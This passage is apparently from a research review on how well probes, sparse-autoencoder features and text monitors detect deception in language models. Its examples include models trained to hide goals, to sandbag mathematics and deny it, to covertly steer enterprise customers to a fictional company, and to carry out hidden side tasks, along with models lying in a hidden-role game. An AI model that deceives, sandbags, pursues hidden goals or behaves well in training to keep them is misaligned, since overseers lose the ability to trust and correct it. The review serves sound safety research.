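These results are better than earlier ones. *Did You Lie* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) found that detectors improved with model size when a prompt told the model to lie, but did much worse when training had taught it to lie. Seven of the eight hidden-goal models come from that study. But a much simpler method did about as well on them. It compares the probabilities the model assigns to "Yes" and "No" when asked whether it told the truth. Its median AUROC was 0.913, against 0.908 for the probes, so the probes may detect little that questioning the model wouldn't reveal.

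In the exceptions, it is unclear what the labels mean. The model with a score of 0.63 had learned to underperform at mathematics and deny it. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe works and the label is wrong, because the model may not believe it has this goal when asked. The score rose to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the hidden behavior, which supports their explanation. But any bad score can be explained this way unless there is evidence of the model's beliefs that doesn't come from the probe.

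The team also built a model that steers enterprise customers toward a fictional company called Bird Labs and behaves normally with free users. When the model denied this goal to enterprise customers, the probe detected the lie almost perfectly (0.997), but it flagged only 2% of the same denials to free users. The team suggests that the persona for free users "believes" it has no such goal. Whether those denials are lies depends on whether a lie is defined by the model's beliefs or the persona's, the same choice von Klinski and colleagues had to make about the flat-earther.

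### Features labeled "deception"

Another approach is to look for parts of the model that someone has already labeled. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) define deception by behavior, without assuming anything about beliefs. They placed 38 models in the sixth round of a hidden-role game. The other players asked each model which side it was on, and the model would probably lose if it admitted to being the secret leader. Every model lied at least once.

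The team then examined sparse-autoencoder features, which carry automatically generated labels. In Gemma, features labeled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" stayed inactive during most of the lies, and only a feature for secrecy was reliably active. In Llama-3.3-70B, the team turned more than 100 deception-related features up or down, but the model still claimed to be a Snail when it was the leader of the Slugs. Turning down a feature for bananas stopped the model from mentioning bananas, so the tool could control at least some topics.

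A likely explanation is that a feature labeled from the text that activates it may respond to stories about betrayal without helping to produce false sentences. But these results are preliminary, since the team ran only 2 to 30 trials per model, and knowing that a model lied "at least once" is little help in estimating how often it lies. Bluffing in a game also may not be deception in the sense that matters for safety, since deception is part of the rules.

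DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success with 149 prompts about insider trading, where overall patterns of unlabeled features separated replies that made the trade from refusals. The most informative features concerned financial transactions and securities regulation. The replies differed in whether the model traded, not in whether it lied, so this result isn't evidence about deception.

### Why the labels need beliefs and goals

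In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers can't yet test a detector on the cases that matter most. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. A test needs examples that researchers can confidently label as strategically deceptive or honest, and each label is a claim about the model's beliefs and goals.

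Behavior alone isn't enough to identify deception, as animals show. A stick insect misleads predators without doing anything. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed to relieve itself, then play in the garden. It may want its owner to believe something false, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. One test is whether it keeps whining when the owner is obviously skeptical. The same question applies to a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice, and answering it also requires testing the model under changed circumstances.

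Role-play makes deception harder to label. In one MASK prompt, the model is a secret service agent whom the president asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro described its rigid posture and steady voice before giving its false assurance, which suggests that it was writing fiction. When the researchers asked what job the writer of such prompts probably had, Gemini often guessed AI safety researcher. The researchers acknowledge that the question itself may have raised the suspicion.

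A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. A dataset that labels "I am Qwen" as a lie may be mislabeling an honest mistake.

Beliefs, desires and actions constrain one another. For example, a biologist who knows that an animal is hungry can infer from its movements where it thinks the food is. Researchers are much less sure what a language model wants, if it wants anything, and in a conversation its only actions are more statements. If it says one thing and later the opposite, nothing else in the conversation shows which one it believed. Labels of deception are therefore doubtful, and a high score against them can't show that a detector measures deception, which is a problem of construct validity.

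Defining the target behavior as knowing falsehood, as FIBS does, removes the need to establish intent. Smith and colleagues had considered that option but expected the other problems to return, since researchers must still decide whether fiction counts as false and whether the prompt changed the model's belief. The Bird Labs model and denials of ability are both cases of this kind. Anthropic, on its Alignment Science Blog, counts it as sandbagging when models respond to harmful questions by denying abilities that they readily show elsewhere. Smith and colleagues leave open whether models that deny their abilities are aware of having them.

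### Useful without a settled definition?

One could argue that a detector can work without a theory of the behavior it detects. Hollinsworth and colleagues have good evidence for this view. They gave agents an ordinary task and, in some runs, a hidden instruction to carry out a second task that the user hadn't asked for. After each step, they asked whether the agent had done anything the user did not request, and compared the probe's scores for "Yes" and "No". On one benchmark, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. The gap was larger when the threshold was set to give false alarms on only 1% of harmless steps. One probe then caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the largest Qwen model's harmful steps than a text monitor did.

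A probe that only detected the hidden instruction wouldn't perform this well, because the harmless steps included some from the same runs, before the agent had started on the second task. Another language model labeled each action by the task it served, so the labels don't depend on the agent's beliefs, and a person can check them.

Smith and colleagues largely accept this use. They write that detecting specific, observable behavior in current models would be a worthwhile but different goal. They object to relying on a detector when its output is the only evidence. If a probe flags a model as lying about a hidden goal and nothing in the model's behavior confirms it, the developer has to decide from the probe's score alone whether to halt a release. Cooney and colleagues judged the detectors they tested too weak to support such claims confidently, though possibly useful alongside other tools.

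The remedy for a false statement also depends on its cause. Developers can measure a reflex such as flattery from the model's outputs and train it away. A model that deceives strategically might behave well during that training to keep its goal, so developers who mistake strategy for reflex could leave the deception in place.

Someone has to decide what even a purely practical detector should catch. Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits that withhold information. One hides from regulators that the model can write malware, another withholds the home addresses of public figures, and a third withholds a diagnosis from a user with chest pain and sends them to emergency care. A detector for concealment would flag all three, but a developer would want to remove only the first.

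The reply about the smoke alarm is therefore right about sabotage, where people can apply the definition "the agent did something the user didn't ask for" by looking at what happened. For hidden goals, researchers would still have to say what counts as having one, and whether a model has it while talking to a free user.
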